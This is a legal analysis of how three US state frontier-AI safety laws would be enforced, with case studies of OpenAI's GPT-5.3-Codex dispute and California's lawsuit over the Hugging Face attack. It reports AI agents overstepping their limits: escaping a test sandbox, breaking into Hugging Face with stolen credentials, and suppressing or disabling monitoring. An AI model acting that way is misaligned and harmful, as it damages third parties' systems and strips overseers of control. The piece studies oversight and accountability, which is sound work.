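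The attorney general is also more likely to see evidence of a problem in New York than in California. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the supervising office within 72 hours, and the office must consider passing those reports to the attorney general. It must also consider passing on the summaries of risk from internal use, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. The office can decide not to, but California's law has no requirement even to consider it. However, the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections like those in SB 53, as Morrison Foerster notes. An employee who knows that a test never took place would have to rely on other laws for protection.

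### Illinois's penalty clause and its delayed framework duty

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 and presented it as part of a push by states to fill a gap left by Congress, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that the Illinois House passed it unanimously.

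The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law, $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. As in California, the action must be "brought exclusively by the Attorney General", and the act rules out any private right of action under it. Its penalty clause covers the same failures as the other two states' laws, plus failure to get the annual audit. The clause doesn't mention injunctions, but the act preserves remedies under existing law.

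Penalties go into the Attorney General Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund. If the Attorney General's office can spend that money on its own work, as the fund's name suggests, penalties from successful cases could help pay for later ones.

Like the office in New York, Illinois's emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day over its registration. But the act's operative sections don't give the agency, or anyone else, a general power to write rules. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, would have provided for the attorney general to write rules.

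SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but its framework duty starts a year later. During 2027, Illinois will require large developers to register, report incidents and publish transparency reports, but not to maintain a framework. They will already have one because California and New York require it, and the Illinois penalty clause covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general could try to apply that wording to a breach in 2027. The developer would respond that it can't owe a penalty for breaking a duty that hasn't begun, and a judge would probably agree.

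### How an audit could steer the attorney general

From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

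The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

In the example of the model that got three more weeks of training, the auditor would have to decide whether the promise covered the released version. The auditor may be the first outsider with access to the company's internal records who has had to interpret the promise in writing.

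If the auditor calls the missing test a material deviation, the attorney general receives a signed expert finding and an explanation of what happened without opening an investigation. The office doesn't have to sue, but the finding is public unless the developer has grounds to redact it, so journalists and legislators can ask why the office did nothing. A busy office would find it easier to pursue this breach than to look for one that the auditor missed, and over time it might bring few cases that didn't start with an audit.

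If the auditor finds substantial compliance, the attorney general will find it harder to sue. The finding doesn't bind the attorney general or a judge, and the penalty clause omits the word "substantially", so a developer could pass its audit and still owe a penalty. But its lawyers would probably use the report to argue that any violation was minor. They would also use it to rebut a claim that the company lied about following its framework, because the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general would need a good reason to contradict an expert who had seen more of the evidence.

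The auditor might not deserve that much influence. The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient even though its fee doesn't depend on the result. The act requires "demonstrated competence" but doesn't create a licence or a register, unlike the law California passed two months later. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which are unlikely to cover how much extra training makes an old safety test obsolete.

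The attorney general would have difficulty checking the auditor's work, because both the copy that the developer sends and the copy that the office can request are redacted. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports in the attorney general's possession from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected the office to obtain some, presumably through its investigative powers.

### Would three states give one framework the same meaning?

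The table compares the three acts. Its row on other penalties and remedies leaves out the attorney general's powers under existing laws, which all three acts preserve.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue for the main penalty | Only the attorney general | The attorney general, with no private right of action | Only the attorney general, with no private right of action |
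| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Other penalties and remedies for the state | None in the penalty section | $1,000 a day for registration failures, plus unpaid costs | $1,000 a day for registration failures, plus unpaid costs |
| Who can write rules on compliance | Nobody | The office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody under a general power |
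| Required outside auditor | None | None | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

In her announcement, Governor Hochul said that New York's law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark", while Mondaq called it "another unique state standard". The texts mostly support Hochul, since all three laws define a framework in the same words and list essentially the same ten topics. A developer will therefore probably publish one framework for all three states, but different institutions could interpret it differently. The developer that tested its model too early could break a rule in New York and pass an audit in Illinois, while the question remained open in California. These differences could last indefinitely, because neither a rule nor a court decision in one state binds the other two.

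A settlement with one state wouldn't necessarily protect the developer from the others either. None of the three laws gives credit for penalties paid elsewhere, so a single skipped test could cost up to $1 million in each state. The developer would have good reason to negotiate with all three attorneys general together, and state attorneys general often investigate companies jointly. A joint settlement could give the disputed promise one meaning for that company, but through negotiation rather than a ruling.

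Even without a settlement, a developer that sells the same model in all three states can't easily follow three interpretations of one testing promise, so its safest course is to follow the strictest one it knows about. That interpretation is likely to come from New York, whose office can publish a rule before anyone has broken a promise.

A New York rule could also affect enforcement in California. If the rule makes a developer specify in its framework which version of a model it will test, California's attorney general can enforce that commitment too, because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework. The developer could try to avoid this by publishing a supplement that applies only in New York, but it would be awkward to promise more careful testing there for a model it also sells in California.

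Federal standards could make enforcement in Illinois differ from enforcement in California and New York. In California and New York, a developer can substitute a designated federal standard only for the state's incident-reporting rules. Illinois's emergency management agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that match the state's requirements on incident reporting and outside audits and aim to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. A developer that declares its intent to follow a designated standard then complies with the whole Illinois act to the extent that it meets that standard. Federal officials could end up determining what compliance means for that developer in Illinois, while the attorneys general of California and New York would still be enforcing the developer's own framework.

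## The first public accusation under SB 53: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

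The framework in question is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". It commits the company not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI launched as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

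The dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging their work. The framework links these safeguards to High cybersecurity capability in models that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale. The Midas Project read this to mean that the High classification was enough to trigger them. OpenAI said it owed them only if that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. It conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that autonomy made no difference. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode had sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*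 (2025). An outside analysis from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had listed the safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cybersecurity capability alone.

OpenAI had itself published much of the relevant evidence. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring fell short of what a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment would need. That admission is strong evidence of a breach on the Midas Project's reading. On OpenAI's reading, a breach also depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute measures and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that these could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing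 tasks autonomously.

It was also unclear which document SB 53 made binding. OpenAI has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to the statute's own definition of catastrophic risk. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Anthropic also has two documents: a thinner framework for legal compliance, published just before SB 53 took effect, and a voluntary policy in which it kept its more detailed commitments. If a court decided that the Preparedness Framework was voluntary in the same way, OpenAI could have broken it without breaking SB 53. OpenAI's reported reply in February didn't raise this argument.

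### What the Midas Project could file

SB 53 has no formal complaint procedure for an outsider who thinks a developer has broken its framework. Members of the public can report only safety incidents, and a missing safeguard is not one. The protected route to the attorney general is for employees. Like anyone else, The Midas Project could still write to the attorney general and attach the system card.

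The attorney general's office would not have to answer. SB 53 sets no deadline for a reply, unlike California's Political Reform Act, which sets one of 120 days. After *City of Campbell v. Mosk*, a court would almost certainly refuse to order the attorney general to act. Even a reply agreeing with the Midas Project would only have been the office's opinion.

In February a representative told Nolan that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including new ones on AI, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of December 2026, the office had made no other known public comment on the accusation and had announced no investigation, lawsuit or settlement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That suit is based on public nuisance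 and the UCL, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The Midas Project had renewed its accusation soon after the attack, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. The models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI was required to have the safeguards even under its own interpretation. He may be right about the July models, but GPT-5.3-Codex was not one of them, so his argument doesn't settle whether OpenAI complied in February. In the same article, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, although her February report had described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California.

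### What a private lawsuit would have required

If SB 53 had let private parties sue over framework violations, a plaintiff would still have needed standing, a legally recognized stake in the dispute. The Midas Project had apparently lost nothing, so it could have sued only if the legislature had allowed suits by people without a loss. A business that paid for GPT-5.3-Codex because it trusted OpenAI's framework would have had a better claim to standing, but it would have had to prove that reliance.

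In the complaint, the plaintiff would then have had to commit to a reading of the clause. The plaintiff might have alleged that High cybersecurity capability triggers the safeguards, that OpenAI classified the model as High and used it widely inside the company, and that its monitoring was inadequate. Most of this could have come from the system card.

OpenAI would probably have responded with a demurrer, arguing that the alleged facts could not be a breach because the clause also requires long-range autonomy. Its own statement that the wording was ambiguous would have made this argument harder to win, because OpenAI would have been asking the judge to reject the other reading before seeing any evidence. If the judge had accepted the argument, the plaintiff could have appealed and perhaps obtained a precedent. If the judge had found both readings possible, the case would probably have moved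 on to evidence, including drafts of the clause and the records of the internal group that advised on the launch.

A judge might have dismissed the case for lack of standing without interpreting the clause, or the parties might have settled first. Otherwise, the judge would have had to address, in the first stage of the case, what the clause could mean. The table compares that stage with what the public actually has.

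| | A private lawsuit that reached a ruling on a demurrer | The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | A complaint setting out the clause, the facts and the alleged breach | Public statements by the Midas Project and its supporters |
| Company's answer | A legal argument that the other side can rebut | A note in the system card and statements from a spokesperson |
| Evidence | The alleged facts, with internal documents to follow if the case survives | Whatever OpenAI chose to publish |
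| Official response | A judge's decision on whether the alleged facts could be a breach | A refusal to confirm or deny an investigation |

Gallagher complains that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships. A private lawsuit wouldn't have done that either, since GPT-5.3-Codex was already on sale, but it could have produced an interpretation in time for later models.

### Did the attorney general agree with OpenAI?

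One explanation for the inaction is that the office studied the clause and decided that OpenAI was right, or at least that a judge might think so. The "probably" in the April 2025 analysis gives this some support, because it shows there was doubt about the clause ten months before the dispute began. The November lawsuit also supports it a little. The one-year limit for seeking an SB 53 penalty had not passed, so Bonta could have added a claim over GPT-5.3-Codex to his case against OpenAI, but press accounts mention no such claim. However, with an actual cyberattack to prove, he might not have wanted to spend time on a dispute over the clause and a different model.

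The other explanation is that the office had more pressing work. In November 2025, Bonta was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Three months later, the office may not have had anyone who could judge whether a model lacked long-range autonomy. The accusation also involved no reported injury or loss. If the release counted as one violation, the state could win at most $1 million from a company that Gallagher says was valued at $730 billion.

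The office moved much faster after the Hugging Face attack. It opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The office seems to be saving its staff for cases with victims, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely. But the evidence is weak, because the office would have had just as much reason to sue over the attack if it had agreed with OpenAI in February. It may also still be investigating GPT-5.3-Codex confidentially.

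Because the attorney general's office won't comment, lawyers for a competitor whose framework has a similar clause can't tell whether the office agreed with OpenAI or was just busy. If it agreed, the competitor can use a High model internally without the extra safeguards until the model shows long-range autonomy, but if it was busy, doing so carries a legal risk that will grow as the office hires more specialists.

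The office has good reasons not to comment on investigations. Confirming one could harm a company that did nothing wrong or alert one that broke the law. It could still publish a short letter when it closes a matter, explaining whether it found the law unclear, found the evidence weak, or had better uses for its staff. SB 53 doesn't require one. A public records request probably wouldn't provide the missing information, at least from employee reports. The digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists those reports as exempt, along with incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use.

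### What official silence means legally

The silence doesn't settle whether OpenAI's reading is legally correct, because a decision not to sue is not a ruling and sets no precedent. A competitor that adopted the same reading could cite the episode as evidence of good faith. That might persuade a judge to treat its violation as less severe, but it probably wouldn't let the competitor escape liability altogether.

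The attorney general, or a successor, can still decide to sue. If the one-year limit on penalties runs from the release, the office has until 5 February 2027 to sue over the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. It may have longer if OpenAI kept using the model internally without the safeguards, because each day of use could arguably be a new violation. If the deadline passes without a suit, OpenAI can no longer be penalized, but other developers still won't know whether it complied.

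The disputed wording may also disappear, since OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, SB 53 also requires large developers to review and update their frameworks at least once a year. A revision wouldn't excuse an earlier breach, but it would give the office less reason to spend money finding out what the old clause meant.

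### Accusations against other developers

Two days after Nolan's first report, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that Google's further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Gallagher presents this as an evasion of Google's own rules but doesn't allege a breach of SB 53. Someone would have to decide what "material" means before Google could owe a penalty, and no court or regulator has publicly done so.

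The accusation against xAI left less room for interpretation because it involved a numerical limit. The company's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew suggested that xAI should heed SB 53, which Newsom had just signed. But the release came months before the law took effect, so the attorney general could not have sought a penalty for it.

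On 12 November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and two other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They sued under the UCL and also allege that the companies' conduct violates SB 53, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*. The groups will first have to show that they can sue without having suffered direct harm. If a judge decides that they can't, the court may never rule on the SB 53 allegation.

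## California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face. He sued under two older and much more general laws rather than SB 53, which had been in force for more than ten months and whose penalties only he could seek.

### From the attack to the complaint

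OpenAI lost control of its models while testing how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods.

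In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta argues that this shows serious gaps in how the company monitored its tests.

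Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in early September. He said then that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. These are all general laws. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

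Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

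OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound similar. But International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure is the company's own count of lost control and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. In one of the other incidents, an OpenAI agent allegedly got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, which would be fairly serious if true.

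Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. An attorney general who gets an inadequate answer to a subpoena can ask a judge to enforce it, but a lawsuit also leads to discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting" of what happened. When Bonta's office announced the suit, it also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

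OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. In September Bonta said that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But the objection is a weak legal defence, because prosecutorial discretion lets an attorney general sue one company without suing its competitors. Bonta was still criticising OpenAI six days after filing, when he wrote in his newsletter that it "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

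### What Bonta alleges, and where SB 53 could come in

The complaint's caption lists the UCL and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. California doesn't seek an SB 53 penalty under either of its two claims.

Bonta alleges under the UCL that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The complaint alleges that the company instead "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

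The allegation that OpenAI breached its internal policies comes closest to SB 53's framework duty. Bonta doesn't identify the policies in that passage, and he uses the alleged breach to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. Under SB 53, he would instead seek a penalty for the breach itself.

The difference changes what a judge has to decide. If a developer's framework promises to "monitor" every internal test of a dangerous model, but its staff only read the logs the next morning, a judge applying SB 53 would ask whether that counts as monitoring under the framework. Under the UCL's ban on fraudulent practices, the judge would ask whether the promise was likely to mislead the public about how closely the company watched its tests. The state could win the UCL case if most readers would have expected live supervision, even if the judge never decided what the framework required.

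SB 53 could still enter the case through the UCL, because a violation of another statute can be an "unlawful" business practice. If Bonta used SB 53 this way, the judge would have to interpret OpenAI's framework. Press accounts don't suggest that he has. The Los Angeles Times says the claim concerns "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, and International Business Times UK's longer account of both claims doesn't mention SB 53.

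Bonta could also use SB 53 to argue that OpenAI's conduct was "unfair." California courts haven't settled on one test of unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has written into a statute. Under the second test, Bonta could cite SB 53 as evidence that the legislature expects large developers to follow their safety promises. He would not have to show that OpenAI had broken SB 53, so the judge could rely on the statute's general purpose without ruling on its details.

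The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the testing's value to society. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that had published nothing about safety could create the same nuisance.

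### Did the attack fall outside SB 53?

KQED reported in July that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason is mostly right, since nobody reported a death or injury, let alone a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes. But the law's definition of an incident also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody gets hurt.

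KQED's second reason is weaker because the exclusion is narrower than KQED's description suggests. It covers deception only in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so Bonta could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. OpenAI would have a better argument that finding a flaw in a software service isn't deception. On that view, the July escape wasn't reportable, regardless of the exclusion.

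A later discovery fits the definition better. Bonta also points out that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this to OpenAI during ordinary work, no exclusion for evaluations would help the company, but the state would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

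A developer can also owe a penalty for breaking its framework even if no incident occurs. Bonta could have alleged that OpenAI tested its models without safeguards its framework required, whether or not the attack was reportable.

He would then have faced the questions left unresolved from GPT-5.3-Codex about which document is binding and whether the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy. OpenAI would have found it harder to deny that the agents were autonomous, since they had reportedly worked on their own for days, but it could still have argued that the Preparedness Framework was voluntary.

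### Why Bonta may have preferred older laws

In his public statements about the suit, Bonta has discussed OpenAI's conduct but not his choice of statute, so his reasons for that choice can only be inferred. The table compares what each law would have offered him.

| | SB 53's penalty section | UCL | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state has to prove | A listed violation, such as failing to comply with a framework | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Unreasonable harm or danger to a community or many people |
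| How the framework matters | It sets the standard the developer has to meet | It may be evidence of a misleading statement | It may show what the developer knew about the danger |
| Court orders | None | An injunction | Abatement, an order to remove the nuisance |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus restitution | No civil penalty, but possibly the cost of abatement |

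The most obvious attraction is the injunction. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for that. The complaint's full title slightly supports this explanation because it lists abatement and an injunction before civil penalties.

Bonta also asks for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. The *Korea Supply* ruling concerned individual plaintiffs, so it doesn't prevent the attorney general from asking. To order disgorgement, the court would have to work out how much OpenAI gained by testing its models less carefully, which would be difficult because the company earns its revenue from finished products, not from the tests.

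General law also lets Bonta avoid the argument over which document is binding, because a statement can be misleading whether it appears in a statutory framework, a voluntary policy or a blog post. The UCL's four-year time limit lets him include statements from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That may be useful, because he alleges that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while repeatedly assuring the public that it had suitable safeguards.

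These advantages explain why he used the UCL but not why he left out SB 53, since he could have sought its penalties in the same complaint. He may have left it out because an SB 53 claim would probably have brought a jury into a case that a judge could otherwise try alone. That might have slowed the case down for what could be a fairly small penalty.

Another possible reason is a lack of evidence. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the office would need internal records showing how the company classified its experimental models and which safeguards it used. Bonta says OpenAI refused to hand over such details. He could wait for discovery and then ask the court to let him amend the complaint. If the one-year limit on SB 53 penalties runs from the breach, he has until July 2027 to add a claim over the attack itself.

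The lack of evidence seems the more likely explanation. Bonta complains at length about missing documents, and a claim about public statements needs fewer internal records than one about compliance. But the office may instead have decided that it would lose under SB 53.

### How the UCL penalties could add up

In its complaint, the state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. It names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and may name up to 100 more later.

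At $2,500 each, 400 violations equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, or 200 if a judge penalizes both named defendants for every violation. Neither the UCL nor SB 53 defines how to count violations, so the total depends heavily on what the judge decides to count. The table shows some possibilities. The figures for agents and automated actions come from accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and the figure of one million consumers is assumed to show the arithmetic.

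| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action in the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Each misled consumer | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Counting by incident produces a very small penalty. If Bonta proved all 80 incidents and won the maximum from both defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for one violation. If each incident had also been a separate breach of OpenAI's framework, SB 53 would have allowed up to $80 million, or 200 times as much.

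Counting violations by agent or by action seems hard to justify, because the UCL penalizes a company's business practices. OpenAI decided to run a test in a flawed sandbox, not to attack Hugging Face 17,000 times.

Counting violations by consumer has a better basis in case law. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties against the company for marketing pelvic mesh implants without properly disclosing their risks. The trial judge had counted individual deceptive communications, including the instruction leaflets packed with the devices, and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. The appellate court upheld roughly 240,000 of these violations but removed about $42 million in penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state hadn't proved what the representatives said.

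Bonta would have trouble using the same method against OpenAI. Every mesh device came with a leaflet, so the number of devices roughly matched the number of times the company had repeated its message. A ChatGPT subscription doesn't come with a description of how OpenAI monitors its experimental agents. Bonta would need to show how many people received the misleading statements, and relatively few customers read a technical report before subscribing. It would be easier with a statement on a page that every customer saw.

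Even then, the judge wouldn't have to award the maximum. At the rate in the mesh case, the two defendants would owe $2.5 billion for a million misled consumers, instead of $5 billion. The judge could choose a much lower rate, since the UCL requires courts to consider factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets.

This way of counting makes the penalty depend more on the size of the audience than on the danger. A company that told ten million customers a minor falsehood about its tests could owe more than a company that told a few hundred specialists a serious one. In principle, SB 53 instead ties each penalty to the severity of the violation, and it doesn't require the state to show that anyone read the framework.

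### What a judgment could settle

The first useful ruling could come early, on a demurrer. OpenAI will probably file one arguing that promises such as "robust monitoring" are too vague to mislead anyone, and that the danger of future attacks on unspecified computers is too speculative to be a nuisance.

The judge's ruling on vague promises would matter to every developer that publishes a framework. If the judge accepts OpenAI's argument, a company could protect itself from a UCL claim by keeping its promises general, which would also make them harder to break under SB 53. If the judge rejects it, vague wording becomes riskier, because the public may read more into a phrase than the company intended. Developers would then have a reason to describe their safeguards more precisely or more modestly.

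After a trial, the judge could also decide whether it is unfair under the UCL for a company to ignore its own safety policies. A ruling that it is would create something close to a legal duty to follow them. That duty could apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which don't face SB 53's penalties, and to policies that a company calls voluntary. But other developers could still contest it until an appellate court published an opinion.

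An injunction would affect OpenAI more directly. Ho told Myrow that a judge could order the company to improve its monitoring of agents and adopt other safeguards. The order could, for example, require a person to watch every test in which an agent could attack other computers, and to be able to cut the agent's network access immediately. OpenAI would probably also add this requirement to its framework, since a framework that described weaker monitoring would be out of date. Failing to watch such a test could then violate both the order and SB 53.

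That would make OpenAI's framework clearer, but no one would have interpreted the old version. A judge can decide that OpenAI misled the public about its sandboxes without deciding whether the Preparedness Framework is binding under SB 53 or what triggers its safeguards against misalignment. The judge would also have no reason to decide how to count violations of SB 53 or what makes one severe. Even if Bonta wins everything he has asked for under the UCL and the nuisance law, a competitor with a clause like OpenAI's still won't know what it requires.

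A settlement would leave even more questions unresolved. Myrow notes that court cases can reveal a lot about technology companies, but only if the parties don't settle before trial. OpenAI could accept new monitoring requirements in a consent judgment while denying that it broke any law. Competitors would see the requirements, but they couldn't tell whether Bonta thought the law mandated them or OpenAI had agreed to them to end the case.

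According to KPBS, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Evidence of this might help a safety employee who sues under SB 53's whistleblower provision.

### What states without a framework law have done

Other attorneys general acted before Bonta. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, directing the company to preserve all materials relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Park says all 15 are Republicans and describes the letter as preparation for possible lawsuits. The letter didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular law, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks sanctions if a case follows. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania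 Attorney General's Office, presents the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability.

Alabama went further on 24 August, when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). According to the subpoena, he relied on section 8-19-9 of the state code, which is part of Alabama's law on deceptive trade practices. Alabama has no framework statute, but it served its subpoena more than a month before California served its own.

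Marshall's subpoena shows how much an attorney general can demand under general investigative powers. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, he asked for the name of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern. SB 53 relies on employees to approach the attorney general themselves, whereas Alabama asked their employer to identify them. The names could lead investigators to people who know about skipped safeguards, but employees who want to stay anonymous may object. The subpoena also defines the attack using an OpenAI blog post and a Hugging Face report as they stood on specified dates in August, so later edits to either wouldn't change what OpenAI has to produce.

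The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. It brought the case under common law and the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states had sued over the chatbot by November, mostly about its effects on children and vulnerable adults.

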